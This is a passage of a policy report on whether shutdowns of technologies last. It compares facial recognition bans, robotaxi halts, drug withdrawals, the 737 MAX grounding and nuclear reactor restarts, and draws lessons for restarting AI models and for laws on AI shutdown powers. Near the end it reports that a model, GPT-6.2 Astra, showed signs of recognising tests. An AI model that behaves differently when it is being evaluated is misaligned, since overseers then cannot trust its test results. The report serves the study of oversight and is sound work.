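Vermont, which had the last near-total state ban on police use of facial recognition, made a smaller change in 2021 by allowing its use in investigations of child sex crimes, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). Few politicians would want to vote against that exemption. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) presented the New Orleans vote as part of a wider trend, but the association represents security equipment sellers and had an interest in encouraging that trend.

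In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to bar its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban was still in force five years later, despite some of the same pressure. Murders rose there too, though from a much lower level, and in June 2022 voters removed the district attorney after a campaign about crime.

But the Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. This may help explain why the ban survived, since officers who can get an occasional search from a neighbouring force have less reason to campaign for a repeal. VPNs may have eased the pressure on Italy's block of ChatGPT in a similar way. A force that relied on the technology before a ban, as New Orleans's did, would also probably miss it more. Three places are too few to separate these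 explanations from ordinary differences in politics.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Shutdowns of driverless cars are easier to track than shutdowns of police software because anyone can see whether the cars are on the road. Three American companies have each had to halt their driverless cars after a serious incident, with three different outcomes.

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo, freeways only |
|---|---|---|---|
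| Why it stopped | A test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018 | A car dragged an injured pedestrian in October 2023 | Cars entered closed construction zones in May and November 2026 |
| Time off the road | Nine months | Driverless rides never resumed | Two months, then again from 11 November |
| What decided the outcome | New safeguards and a willing state | Its owner stopped paying | A software fix that did not last |

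Uber's car struck Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The company stopped testing everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh, with Pennsylvania's approval. It put two employees in each car instead of one, kept to low speeds and good weather, and left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on.

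Federal investigators later found that the employee in the Tempe car had been watching a video on her phone, and that the software was not designed to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The changes addressed much of this, so the restart looks defensible. But Uber needed only one state to agree, and it could choose which one to ask. A company that can move to another jurisdiction will naturally look for the regulator with the fewest objections. Uber sold the self-driving business in December 2020, and from 2023 its customers in some cities could order a Waymo car through its app.

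Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had fewer options. A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide.

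After the regulator stopped its cars, Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors ended its funding that December, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, and this decision, rather than the regulator's order, kept the cars off the road. The company had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Research on sunk costs suggests that such spending would make General Motors persist, and it did keep funding Cruise for 14 months after the cars were stopped. Riders had little reason to demand Cruise's return because Waymo's cars were still running in San Francisco.

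Waymo is the most useful of the three cases because it restarted after a repair and then had the same kind of trouble again. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. One passenger complained that a car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to improve how the software recognised such scenes and chose routes (Talk 650 KSTE, 2026, *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix*). Holt (2026) reported on 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, that the cars were returning to freeways.

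On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV saw a pattern that had persisted despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps after May. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November.

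Waymo went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The rides were still suspended on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on the pause in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. Customers could still take city-street rides, which made up most of Waymo's service, and this should make the pause easier to sustain.

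The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo has the burden of proof, but this condition doesn't specify what would count as proof, and the company presumably thought that its July software was effective too.

When a fault is rare, it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Waymo's cars had been back for 99 days when they drove into the closure near Burlingame. If the July update had achieved nothing, and the fault caused an incident once every 100 days on average, the company would still have had a 37% chance of getting through those 99 days without one. To be 95% confident that incidents happened less often than that, it would need about 300 days without any. Waiting that long with driverless cars on the road would delay the answer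 and put road workers at risk. Waymo could instead stage hundreds of construction closures on a test track, including ones missing from its maps, and the DMV could set the number its cars must pass. Waymo is also still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, who can intervene when the software fails.

Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, points out that this was the year's second halt. Waymo had identified a fault and changed the software before it resumed in July, so that restart was not reckless. But it shows why a repair alone is not enough reason to restart, since somebody also has to establish that the repair worked.

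### Restarts and shutdowns that nobody reports

All of these records depend on what people notice and write down. Quiet restarts attract little attention because those responsible have reason not to announce them, and successful shutdowns attract little because there is no new event to report. News coverage goes to dramatic returns, such as when a banned profiling system resurfaces or a city council reverses its own vote.

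Uneven news coverage can distort the record of how often systems return after a shutdown. Suppose organisations switch off 100 systems and 40 come back, 20 openly and 20 quietly. Journalists follow up most of the open returns but few of the other 80 cases.

| What happened | Actual number | Number that journalists later report |
|---|---|---|
| Returned openly | 20 | 16 |
| Returned quietly | 20 | 2 |
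| Stayed off | 60 | 6 |

The true return rate is 40% of the 100 systems, but only 24 have a reported fate, and 18 of those came back. Counting only those 24 gives a rate of 75%, while assuming that the other 76 stayed off gives 18%. The two collections of cancelled algorithms can lead readers to the lower estimate, and a list of well-known controversies can lead them to the higher one.

The bias is probably worst for software that officials use on people who don't know about it. Dutch residents couldn't see the agencies linking their data, and only a freedom-of-information request revealed the practice. New Orleans police hid their use of facial recognition from the city council for years. A robotaxi or grounded aircraft that is back in use is much harder to hide, so the records of those restarts are likely to be more complete. Even so, California's order to Waymo did not become public for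 six days.

Redden and colleagues recommend that governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. A register could also record when and why each system was shut down and any later return, including one under a new name or through an outside supplier. Researchers could then count restarts instead of relying on the ones that reporters happened to find. Agencies that want to hide a system would leave it off the register, so somebody independent would still need the power to inspect their contracts and data.

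## Historical comparison: medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Nobody knows how many cancelled public algorithms have come back into use. Withdrawals and returns of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors are better documented, because regulators usually publish one decision when they stop a product and another when they let it return. The pressure to restart was often intense, with some coming from patients for whom no other treatment worked and some from the government of a country that was importing fuel to replace its nuclear power.

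### Alosetron's restricted return

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhoea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in February 2000. By November the agency had reviewed 70 serious cases of harm, at least three of them fatal. Most patients had ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, and some had severe constipation. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug at the end of the month.

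Alosetron had helped far more people than it had hurt. By the figures in *Pharmacotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, for every 800 patients who take the drug, about 200 get an overall improvement they would not otherwise have had, and about one develops ischaemic colitis. But the hazard was real. *Efficacy and safety of 5-hydroxytryptamine 3 receptor antagonists in irritable bowel syndrome* pooled randomised trials and found nine cases of colitis among patients taking alosetron and none in the comparison groups.

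Severe irritable bowel syndrome can keep people at home for fear of not reaching a toilet in time. Many former users wrote to the FDA asking for the drug back, and some testified at a public meeting of its outside advisers in April 2002. The advisers supported a restricted return, and the FDA approved one in June.

The drug was the same apart from a lower starting dose, but the FDA limited it to women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved. Doctors had to declare that they could recognise and treat the complications, and patients had to sign an agreement setting out the risks. Prescriptions stayed far below their level in 2000.

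Critics accused the FDA of giving in to lobbying, which is partly fair, since the campaign clearly influenced when the agency reconsidered alosetron. But the original objection was that the drug's benefits did not justify the harm across everyone taking it, including people with mild symptoms. The same one-in-800 risk may be worth taking for a woman who can't leave the house. The restrictions addressed the objection by limiting who could take the drug, without making it safer for those who still did.

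The FDA ended the restricted programme in 2023, after studies of patients showed a better safety record than the agency had first expected, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. Some of that record may be due to the restrictions, which meant that the doctors prescribing the drug were watching for problems. The record may not stay as good without them.

### Natalizumab and a hazard nobody could repair

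Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody for multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one-year results from trials that were still running. Three patients then developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal, and two of them died. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* reports that Biogen Idec withdrew the drug in February 2005.

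Nobody could repair natalizumab the way engineers can rewrite faulty software, because its benefit and its hazard come from much the same mechanism. The drug keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they would attack the nerves, but those cells also seem to control the common virus that causes PML.

Researchers checked more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials for infections that doctors had missed. They estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 for patients treated for an average of 18 months. In March 2006, patients told an FDA advisory committee that they would accept that risk, and the committee voted unanimously for the drug's return. The drug returned to the market in June, 16 months after it was withdrawn.

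The FDA attached its most prominent kind of warning to natalizumab. It also required every patient and prescribing doctor to enrol in a programme called TOUCH, as *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* describes. Doctors learned much more about the risk once patients were taking the drug again.

| Patients | Cases of PML per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| In the trials, as estimated before the return | About 1 |
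| Treated worldwide, according to later data | About 4 |
| With no antibodies to the virus | Fewer than 0.1 |
| With antibodies, earlier immune-suppressing drugs and over two years of treatment | Up to 23 |

PML turned out to be four times as common as the estimate the committee had relied on, mainly because people stayed on the drug longer than they had in the trials. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* gives a survival rate of 70–75% for people who develop PML, which implies roughly one death for every 1,000 patients treated with the drug. Survivors are often left disabled.

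The committee may still have been right. Doctors can now use an antibody test to tell which patients have a tiny risk and which should consider switching drugs. Nobody could have learned this while the drug was off the market, because no new patients were taking it. But the knowledge came from patients who fell ill. They had at least accepted the risk for themselves, while a bystander harmed by someone else's AI system has not.

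The monitoring is also incomplete. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* notes that some doctors do not test for the antibodies, and that the programme does not require those who do to report the results. A single negative test isn't enough either, because between 8.5% and 10.3% of patients who test negative turn positive each year. After two years, about one in six to one in five would have moved into the positive group without knowing it, unless somebody tested them again.

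In both cases the hazard remained, but the regulator decided that some patients would be worse off without the drug and said so on the label. That is about as honest as a restart with an unresolved hazard can be, and it gave doctors a reason to keep watching for harm.

### How common is a return?

The two drugs are famous partly because they are unusual. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, textbooks and medical journals for drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects. They included drugs that later returned to the market, but did not calculate how often this happened. People usually cite only a handful of American cases, and the rate is probably low, though no one seems to have calculated it properly.

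Of the 462 withdrawn drugs in Onakpoya and colleagues' review, only 43 were withdrawn everywhere, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. The review had no data on where each drug had been approved, so some of those 179 may never have been sold anywhere else. Still, authorities looking at the same drug often reach different decisions.

The best evidence behind 71% of the withdrawals was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Acting on weak evidence makes sense when people may be dying, but some of those decisions will have been mistakes. Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, was probably one. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits alleging that it caused birth defects, which later research did not support. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. By then, pregnant women in the United States had gone 30 years without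 an approved drug for the condition, so keeping a product off the market can also be a mistake.

Rofecoxib, the painkiller sold as Vioxx, stayed off the market after Merck withdrew it in September 2004. A trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The following February, an FDA committee voted 17 to 15 to allow its return. Ten of the 32 members had recently consulted for companies that made drugs of this kind, and nine of them voted for the return. Without those ten members, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against.

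Merck never brought Vioxx back. It faced thousands of lawsuits, and patients could take other painkillers, including a close relative of Vioxx that was still on sale. The drug therefore stayed off the market even though the official advisers had narrowly voted to let it return. The vote also supports the earlier argument for considering reviewers' stake in the product when choosing them. Nobody on the committee had to defend a personal decision to approve Vioxx, yet members with financial ties voted very differently from those without.

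Dinitrophenol, a less reassuring example, is an industrial chemical that makes people lose weight by speeding up their metabolism and can kill them by overheating the body. The United States stopped its use as a medicine in 1938, and the FDA had to prohibit it again in 1986, after a doctor in Texas had given it to patients at weight-loss clinics. People still buy it online, and some die. It keeps returning because it is cheap, easy to get and in demand, not because a company or patient group persuaded a regulator to allow it again.

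### The 737 MAX: twenty months on the ground

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so.

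Boeing kept announcing when it expected the planes back.

| Date of forecast | What Boeing expected |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Return to service in October 2019 |
| November 2019 | Approval of the software by the end of the year, with deliveries possibly starting in December |
| January 2020 | Approval in the middle of 2020 |

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 13 months after the first of those dates.

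Boeing's shares rose 3.9% on the forecast of possible December deliveries, Fortune (2019) reported. Meanwhile, the company was still building planes it couldn't deliver. In July it had warned that a delay past October might force it to close the production line, and by December a temporary shutdown of the factory at Renton, near Seattle, looked like a real possibility, according to AviationPros' *As 737 Max's Return Slips Out to Mid-February*. Thousands of jobs depended on that factory. Officials who read about this could have felt pressure even if Boeing never called them.

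Airlines were more cautious than the manufacturer. Three days before the November forecast, Southwest and American had said they would keep the MAX out of their schedules until early March 2020.

Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, answered Boeing publicly on 11 December 2019, saying that the agency would not finish before the new year. The next day he summoned Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, to a meeting, and the FAA told Congress that the company was pursuing a schedule that was "not realistic", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief* (2019). The agency's email, quoted more fully in *Boeing’s Fixes to 737 MAX*, also said that Dickson wanted to address the perception that some of Boeing's statements were "designed to force FAA into taking quicker action".

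This was unusual and probably effective. When a company forecasts a date, the regulator looks responsible for any delay. Once Dickson had said that Boeing had come up with the date itself, Boeing was responsible for missing it. Muilenburg lost his job less than two weeks later.

Dickson also described the remaining work instead of giving a date of his own. The FAA still had to publish a report for comment and decide how pilots would be trained, and he promised to fly the plane himself before clearing it, according to AIN's *737 Max Certification Process Will Run into 2020* (2019). Six months later, with relatives of the crash victims present, he told a Senate committee that the process was "not guided by a calendar or schedule" (FAA, 2020).

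### What the extra time bought

The final order required Boeing and the airlines to do the following:

- change MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once in response to a given problem, and can't overpower the pilot;
- separate some wiring that could have short-circuited and moved the tail surfaces;
- test the sensors and make a check flight with each stored aircraft before it carried passengers;
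- train every pilot in a simulator, which Boeing had long insisted was unnecessary.

MCAS was the known fault in March 2019. Other problems turned up while the planes were grounded. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a failing computer chip could make it hard to recover quickly from a dive. Boeing raised the wiring problem around the end of that year. In early 2020, its staff found rags and tools in the fuel tanks of stored planes. If the MAX had returned to service in October 2019, as Boeing had hoped, it would have flown before anyone had dealt with the wiring.

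The MAX stayed grounded despite the pressure partly because the FAA was firm, but also because other regulators no longer trusted the agency. Europe, Canada and China had made clear that they would review the plane themselves. A hasty American approval would have put relatively few MAXs in the air and might have made the other regulators slower to agree. Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on the plane again until January 2023.

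The victims' families also mattered, because they attended hearings, met officials and objected to proposals they thought too weak. The earlier theory predicted that a shutdown has few defenders, because nobody can point to the people it saves. In this case there were identifiable victims, and their relatives spoke for passengers who would never know they had been at risk. If somebody shuts down an AI system before it does serious harm, there will be no such group to defend the shutdown.

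In March 2020, air travel collapsed because of the pandemic, and airlines that had been short of aircraft began parking the ones they had. Boeing still badly wanted approval, but its customers could wait. We cannot tell whether the FAA would have withheld approval until November 2020 if demand had stayed strong, although it did rebuke Boeing in December 2019, before demand fell.

### Three weeks for the 737 MAX 9

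On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type the next day, approved an inspection method on 24 January, and let each plane fly again once it passed. Alaska Airlines and United were flying some of theirs again within days of the approval.

Investigators found that four bolts had been missing from the panel. The short grounding was reasonable because a mechanic can see whether a panel has its bolts, and the result for one plane is weak evidence about another. MCAS, by contrast, was the same in every MAX, so no inspection could have shown that a particular plane was safe.

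The FAA also treated the aircraft and the factory as separate problems. It let the planes fly again once they had been inspected. But the inspections didn't fix the factory that had sent one out without its bolts, so the agency barred Boeing from increasing production of the MAX until it improved its quality control.

AI faults mostly resemble the MCAS fault. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so any flaw is present in all of them. Operators can't inspect the copies and return the sound ones to service, as airlines can with aircraft when the problem is loose bolts.

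### Japan's reactors, one at a time

Japan shut down all 54 of its nuclear reactors after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 led to meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco). By April 2026, 15 had restarted, according to Nuclear News' *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026), and the total was still 15 in October. Owners have decided to scrap many of the others.

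Japan has faced strong pressure to restart its reactors. It has little fuel of its own and replaced nuclear power with imported coal, oil and gas. Shinzo Abe, prime minister from 2012 to 2020, pushed for restarts despite public anxiety, NDTV (2017) reported.

A reactor nevertheless has to get past several separate obstacles. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan created after the disaster, checks each one against stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power. The governor of the prefecture then has to agree, by custom rather than by law. Residents can also go to court, before or after the restart. The history of one Tepco reactor, unit 6 at the huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, shows how long this can take:

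| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Tepco takes the reactor offline |
| December 2017 | The regulator finds that it meets the new standards |
| April 2021 | The regulator bans Tepco from running the plant because of lapses in security |
| December 2023 | The regulator lifts the ban |
| December 2025 | The governor of Niigata gives formal consent |
| 21 January 2026 | Tepco restarts the reactor and halts it within hours after an alarm |
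| 9 February 2026 | Tepco restarts it again |
| 16 April 2026 | Commercial operation resumes |

*Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 resumes commercial operation*, from the nuclear industry association's information service World Nuclear News, gives an estimate that running units 6 and 7 would raise Tepco's earnings by 100 billion yen a year, about $633 million. If that figure held throughout, the eight years between the regulator's approval and the restart cost the company about 800 billion yen. Few AI developers have yet had a product shut down for so long at so great a loss.

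The security ban is the most informative entry in the table. The regulator imposed it after losing confidence in the people who would run the reactor, even though the reactor had already passed its technical review and had not deteriorated since. Restart decisions in AI have mostly concerned the model and its safeguards, and much less whether the company is fit to operate the model.

The Pioneer's *Japan wins local consent to restart World's largest nuclear plant* reports that the governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, accepted the national government's pledges on safety, emergency response and winning residents' understanding. His consent was more of a bargain than a test. Even sincere pledges can leave a problem unsolved. Japan, for example, is running out of room to store spent fuel and has no workable plan for disposing of it permanently, according to the Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's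 largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). The same report ties the restart to heavy demand for electricity during a global oil crisis. Imported fuel had made the long shutdown bearable, but it was at its least attractive when Tepco's reactor restarted.

In late November 2026, Tepco delayed the restart of a second reactor at the plant after finding a construction problem, according to Paraskova (2026), in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*.

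### When judges turn a reactor off again

Japanese courts have stopped reactors that the regulator had already approved. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu ordered the Kansai Electric Power Company to halt units 3 and 4 at its Takahama plant, at the request of 29 residents of a neighbouring prefecture. Unit 3 had been running for less than six weeks. Unit 4 had shut down automatically three days after its restart because of an electrical fault. The judge ruled that nobody could guarantee the reactors' safety, regardless of the regulator's findings. A year later the Osaka High Court disagreed and lifted the order (World Nuclear News, *High court lifts Takahama injunction*).

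There was a similar dispute over unit 3 of the Ikata plant, on the island of Shikoku. A district court refused to stop the reactor, but a high court ordered it stopped in December 2017, then lifted the order the following September. World Nuclear News' *Injunction lifted on operation of Japanese reactor* notes that the order would have expired at the end of that month anyway.

These judges examined the hazard itself, including how large an earthquake the plants might face and whether a volcano 130 kilometres away could erupt. The American judge in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had looked only at whether officials had acted lawfully. When a court weighs safety, a restart gets a second, independent review, which is probably very valuable, judging by the earlier arithmetic. But judges with no engineering training may then overrule people who have it. The judges contradicted each other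 on much the same evidence, so at least some of them were wrong, and the uncertainty cost utilities money whichever judges were right.

Whether Japan would have been better off with fewer vetoes depends on how safe the idle reactors were. If most were safe by 2018, the country burned a great deal of imported fuel unnecessarily, and the pollution harmed people. If some were not, the delays may have prevented another disaster. The 15 restarted reactors have run without a serious accident so far, but this is only mild evidence that most of the idle reactors were safe, because large earthquakes are rare and the process approved the reactors that looked best.

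### Germany took its reactors apart

Germany had 17 reactors in 2011. It closed eight within months of the Fukushima disaster and set legal closing dates for the rest. This plan was tested hardest in 2022, when Russia cut off most of its gas supply to Germany and electricity prices rose sharply. The government kept the last three reactors running for three and a half months past their deadline of 31 December 2022, then closed them on 15 April 2023.

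That short extension was an exemption that could easily have become permanent, as several parties wanted. But the operators had run down their fuel, let staff go and planned for closure, much as Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts for companies that believe an announcement. Their preparations made a longer extension expensive, which made it easier to keep to the announced shutdown.

German law also requires owners to dismantle closed plants promptly. Workers cut up pipes and steam generators, and in October 2025 demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria. Politicians still call for a return to nuclear power, but a restart looks more like building a new plant with each year of dismantling.

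A closure can last without being wise. Germany burned more coal than it would have with its reactors running, and nobody had found a dangerous fault in the last three. Dismantling them made the decision harder to reconsider, even where reversing it might have been right.

### Palisades and Three Mile Island

Three owners in the United States are trying to restart closed nuclear reactors. "No commercial nuclear reactor is known to have resumed generating electricity" after starting decommissioning, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026).

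| Plant | Closed | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | May 2022 | Fuel loaded, final tests still to come |
| Crane Clean Energy Center (Three Mile Island unit 1), Pennsylvania | 2019 | Environmental review finished, return planned for 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | August 2020 | Owner preparing a restart |

Owners closed all three reactors largely because their electricity cost too much. Duane Arnold's customers expected to save $300 million by switching to cheaper sources, including wind, and the plant shut a couple of months early after a storm damaged it. Demand has since risen, especially from data centres, and two of the plants have contracts with technology companies that will pay extra for carbon-free power. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names Microsoft and Google as the backers. The federal government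 is lending up to $4.4 billion for the restarts.

These plants closed because of the price of power, which has since changed, so the restarts don't show anyone ignoring a danger. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, still objects. He argues that the plants date from an era of milder weather and that their owners are not spending enough to bring them up to a proper standard. A plant that closed because of cost can also have safety questions that nobody had to answer while it was shut.

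Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was shut down for refuelling in March 1979 when the neighbouring reactor, unit 2, partly melted down. Unit 2 never ran again. The accident did not damage unit 1, but the regulator kept it shut down for six and a half years while reviewing the operator's training and management.

Holtec, which bought Palisades to dismantle it, removed the fuel within weeks of the closure. It then decided to restart the plant, with encouragement and money from the state of Michigan. This was possible because all the dismantling done by then was reversible. The contrast with Germany shows that taking a plant out of service doesn't commit anyone to keeping it closed unless the work destroys something that would be expensive to replace.

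In late October 2026, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the Palisades nuclear plant might be running by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*). On 30 November it was in cold shutdown, with the reactor reassembled but not yet started (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). A fuel assembly had tilted out of position in September, and loading had stopped while engineers built a machine to retrieve it.

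The regulator has not yet ruled on an exemption and three licence changes that Constellation, Crane's owner, needs before it can run the reactor. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) quotes the company as saying the work is ahead of schedule.

### What the three industries have in common

| | Medicines | 737 MAX | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart condition | Restricted use and warnings | Listed repairs and pilot training | New safety standards in Japan, a restored licence in the US |
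| Restart authority | The FDA, if the company wants to sell | The FAA, and other regulators abroad | The regulator, plus governors and courts in Japan |
| Substitutes | Few for the worst-affected patients | Older aircraft, then a collapse in travel | Imported fuel in Japan, gas and wind in the US |
| Physical irreversibility | Low | Low | High once dismantling is well advanced |

In almost every case, somebody other than the seller had to approve the return. OpenAI, by contrast, could restore GPT-4o in a day without outside approval. An outside regulator can still make a bad decision, as the vote on Vioxx suggests, but it prevents a company from restarting a product on its own because it is losing money.

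The availability of substitutes seems to explain more about whether a shutdown lasted than how firmly it was enforced. Patients went without Vioxx because they had other painkillers, but fought to get natalizumab back because the alternatives were weaker. Airlines pressed less urgently for the MAX's return once they had lost most of their passengers. Japan is a partial exception, since most of its reactors stayed off even though the substitute for nuclear power was expensive from the start.

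Germany's shutdown was the only one that lasted because it was physically irreversible. In every other case, the product could have returned, and it stayed off because people kept deciding not to bring it back.

### Where AI differs

Returning a reactor or a grounded airliner to service unavoidably takes time. Tepco needed 85 days to get from the first restart of its reactor to commercial operation, and halts during that period exposed faulty parts. Boeing's customers had to bring hundreds of planes out of storage and send thousands of pilots to simulators. These delays are an extra safeguard that nobody had to put in place. A stored AI model can be back in use within hours, so there is time to reconsider only if people deliberately build in a delay.

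The difference is larger because AI models can be copied. There is only one Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, and regulators know where every 737 MAX is, but a copy of a model's weights fits on a few disks. If the weights are public, dinitrophenol is a better comparison than any reactor, because a ban removes the reputable suppliers and leaves the others. Aircraft are a closer comparison for a model that only one company holds, as long as nobody steals the weights.

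AI systems have no obvious equivalent of blowing up a reactor's cooling towers. Deleting the weights comes closest, but the company still has the data, methods and staff to train another model. Replacing a scrapped reactor costs a country billions and takes years, while the cost of training a model as good as last year's tends to fall.

Tests for AI systems are also less settled. The FAA could test the new version of MCAS by feeding it a false sensor reading in a simulator. Flight software behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of recognising tests. Doctors agreed on what counted as a case of PML, but people still disagree about what score on an honesty test would make a model safe to release.

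The older industries needed decades of disasters to develop their tests, and they still get things wrong. The FAA certified the original MAX with the fault in it, trials of natalizumab underestimated its main danger, and Japanese judges disagreed about how large an earthquake a reactor should be built to withstand. Waymo's return to the freeways in July 2026, with a repair that didn't last, resembled the older industries' early history more than their present standards.

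A particular AI system may be easier to keep off than an aircraft because AI models are superseded faster. The MAX was still one of the most modern airliners on sale when its 616-day grounding ended. GPT-4o spent less time than that as ChatGPT's default model. If a leading model were switched off for 616 days, several better ones would be available by the end, and hardly anybody would be asking for the old one. The pressure would have moved to its successors, which might have the same fault.

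## Laws, company policies and proposals: who may order a restart

An AI company can usually restart its own model without a regulator's approval, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Britain have begun to give governments a say in restarting AI models, but most of their texts are about ordering a shutdown, and much of that material is not yet law.

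The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets national authorities act against high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, and lets the European Commission act against general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The United States has relied on export controls. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June with an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

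Several proposals would create powers designed for AI. In July 2026, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each set up an AI regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an emergency power, published as *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026).

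| | Who may order a shutdown | Who may lift it | Evidence needed for a restart | Limit on its length | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | The same authorities | That the system now complies | None | National courts |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | The Commission | No fixed test | None | EU courts |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | No published test | None | Very limited court review |
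| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland security secretary | Presumably the secretary | None stated | None | To the secretary within 48 hours, to a court within 60 days |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (proposals) | Commerce Department | Presumably the same department | Safety evaluations, presumably | None reported | None reported |
| Sobel's amendment (proposal) | A secretary of state | Nobody named | Incident report and steps to prevent a repeat | None | High Court, against enforcement action |

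None of these rules clearly requires a second body to approve a restart, although an independent second approval would greatly reduce the chance of a mistaken restart.

### Europe's stop button and recall powers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, so that their overseers can stop them safely. The overseer usually works for the organisation using the system, such as a bank or a hospital. The article has no rule on who may restart the system, so the decision normally falls to an employer that is losing money while the system is off.

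Under Article 20, a company that supplies a high-risk system must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it if the company has reason to think the system breaks the Act. The company can then judge when the system is fit to return, unless an authority has intervened. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a violation gives the company up to 15 working days to fix it, and can take the system off the national market if the company doesn't. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that it is unclear how this power would work against a system that runs outside the EU.

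Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may first hold talks with the company, make any commitments the company offers legally binding, and close the case. These commitments are easier to enforce than the promises the US government obtained from Anthropic before Fable 5 returned. However, the Act describes them as a way to avoid a recall and has no similar procedure for ending one. The Commission could also accept a commitment before anybody had tested whether it solved the problem.

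### The American approach

Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The officials who use them therefore don't have to set a safety test, publish their evidence or say when a restriction will end. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts their decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Mills notes that an executive order issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic had set up a voluntary framework for AI developers that explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release.

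The AI Kill Switch Act is much more specific about when the government may act. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown, or something milder, only after one of these incidents:

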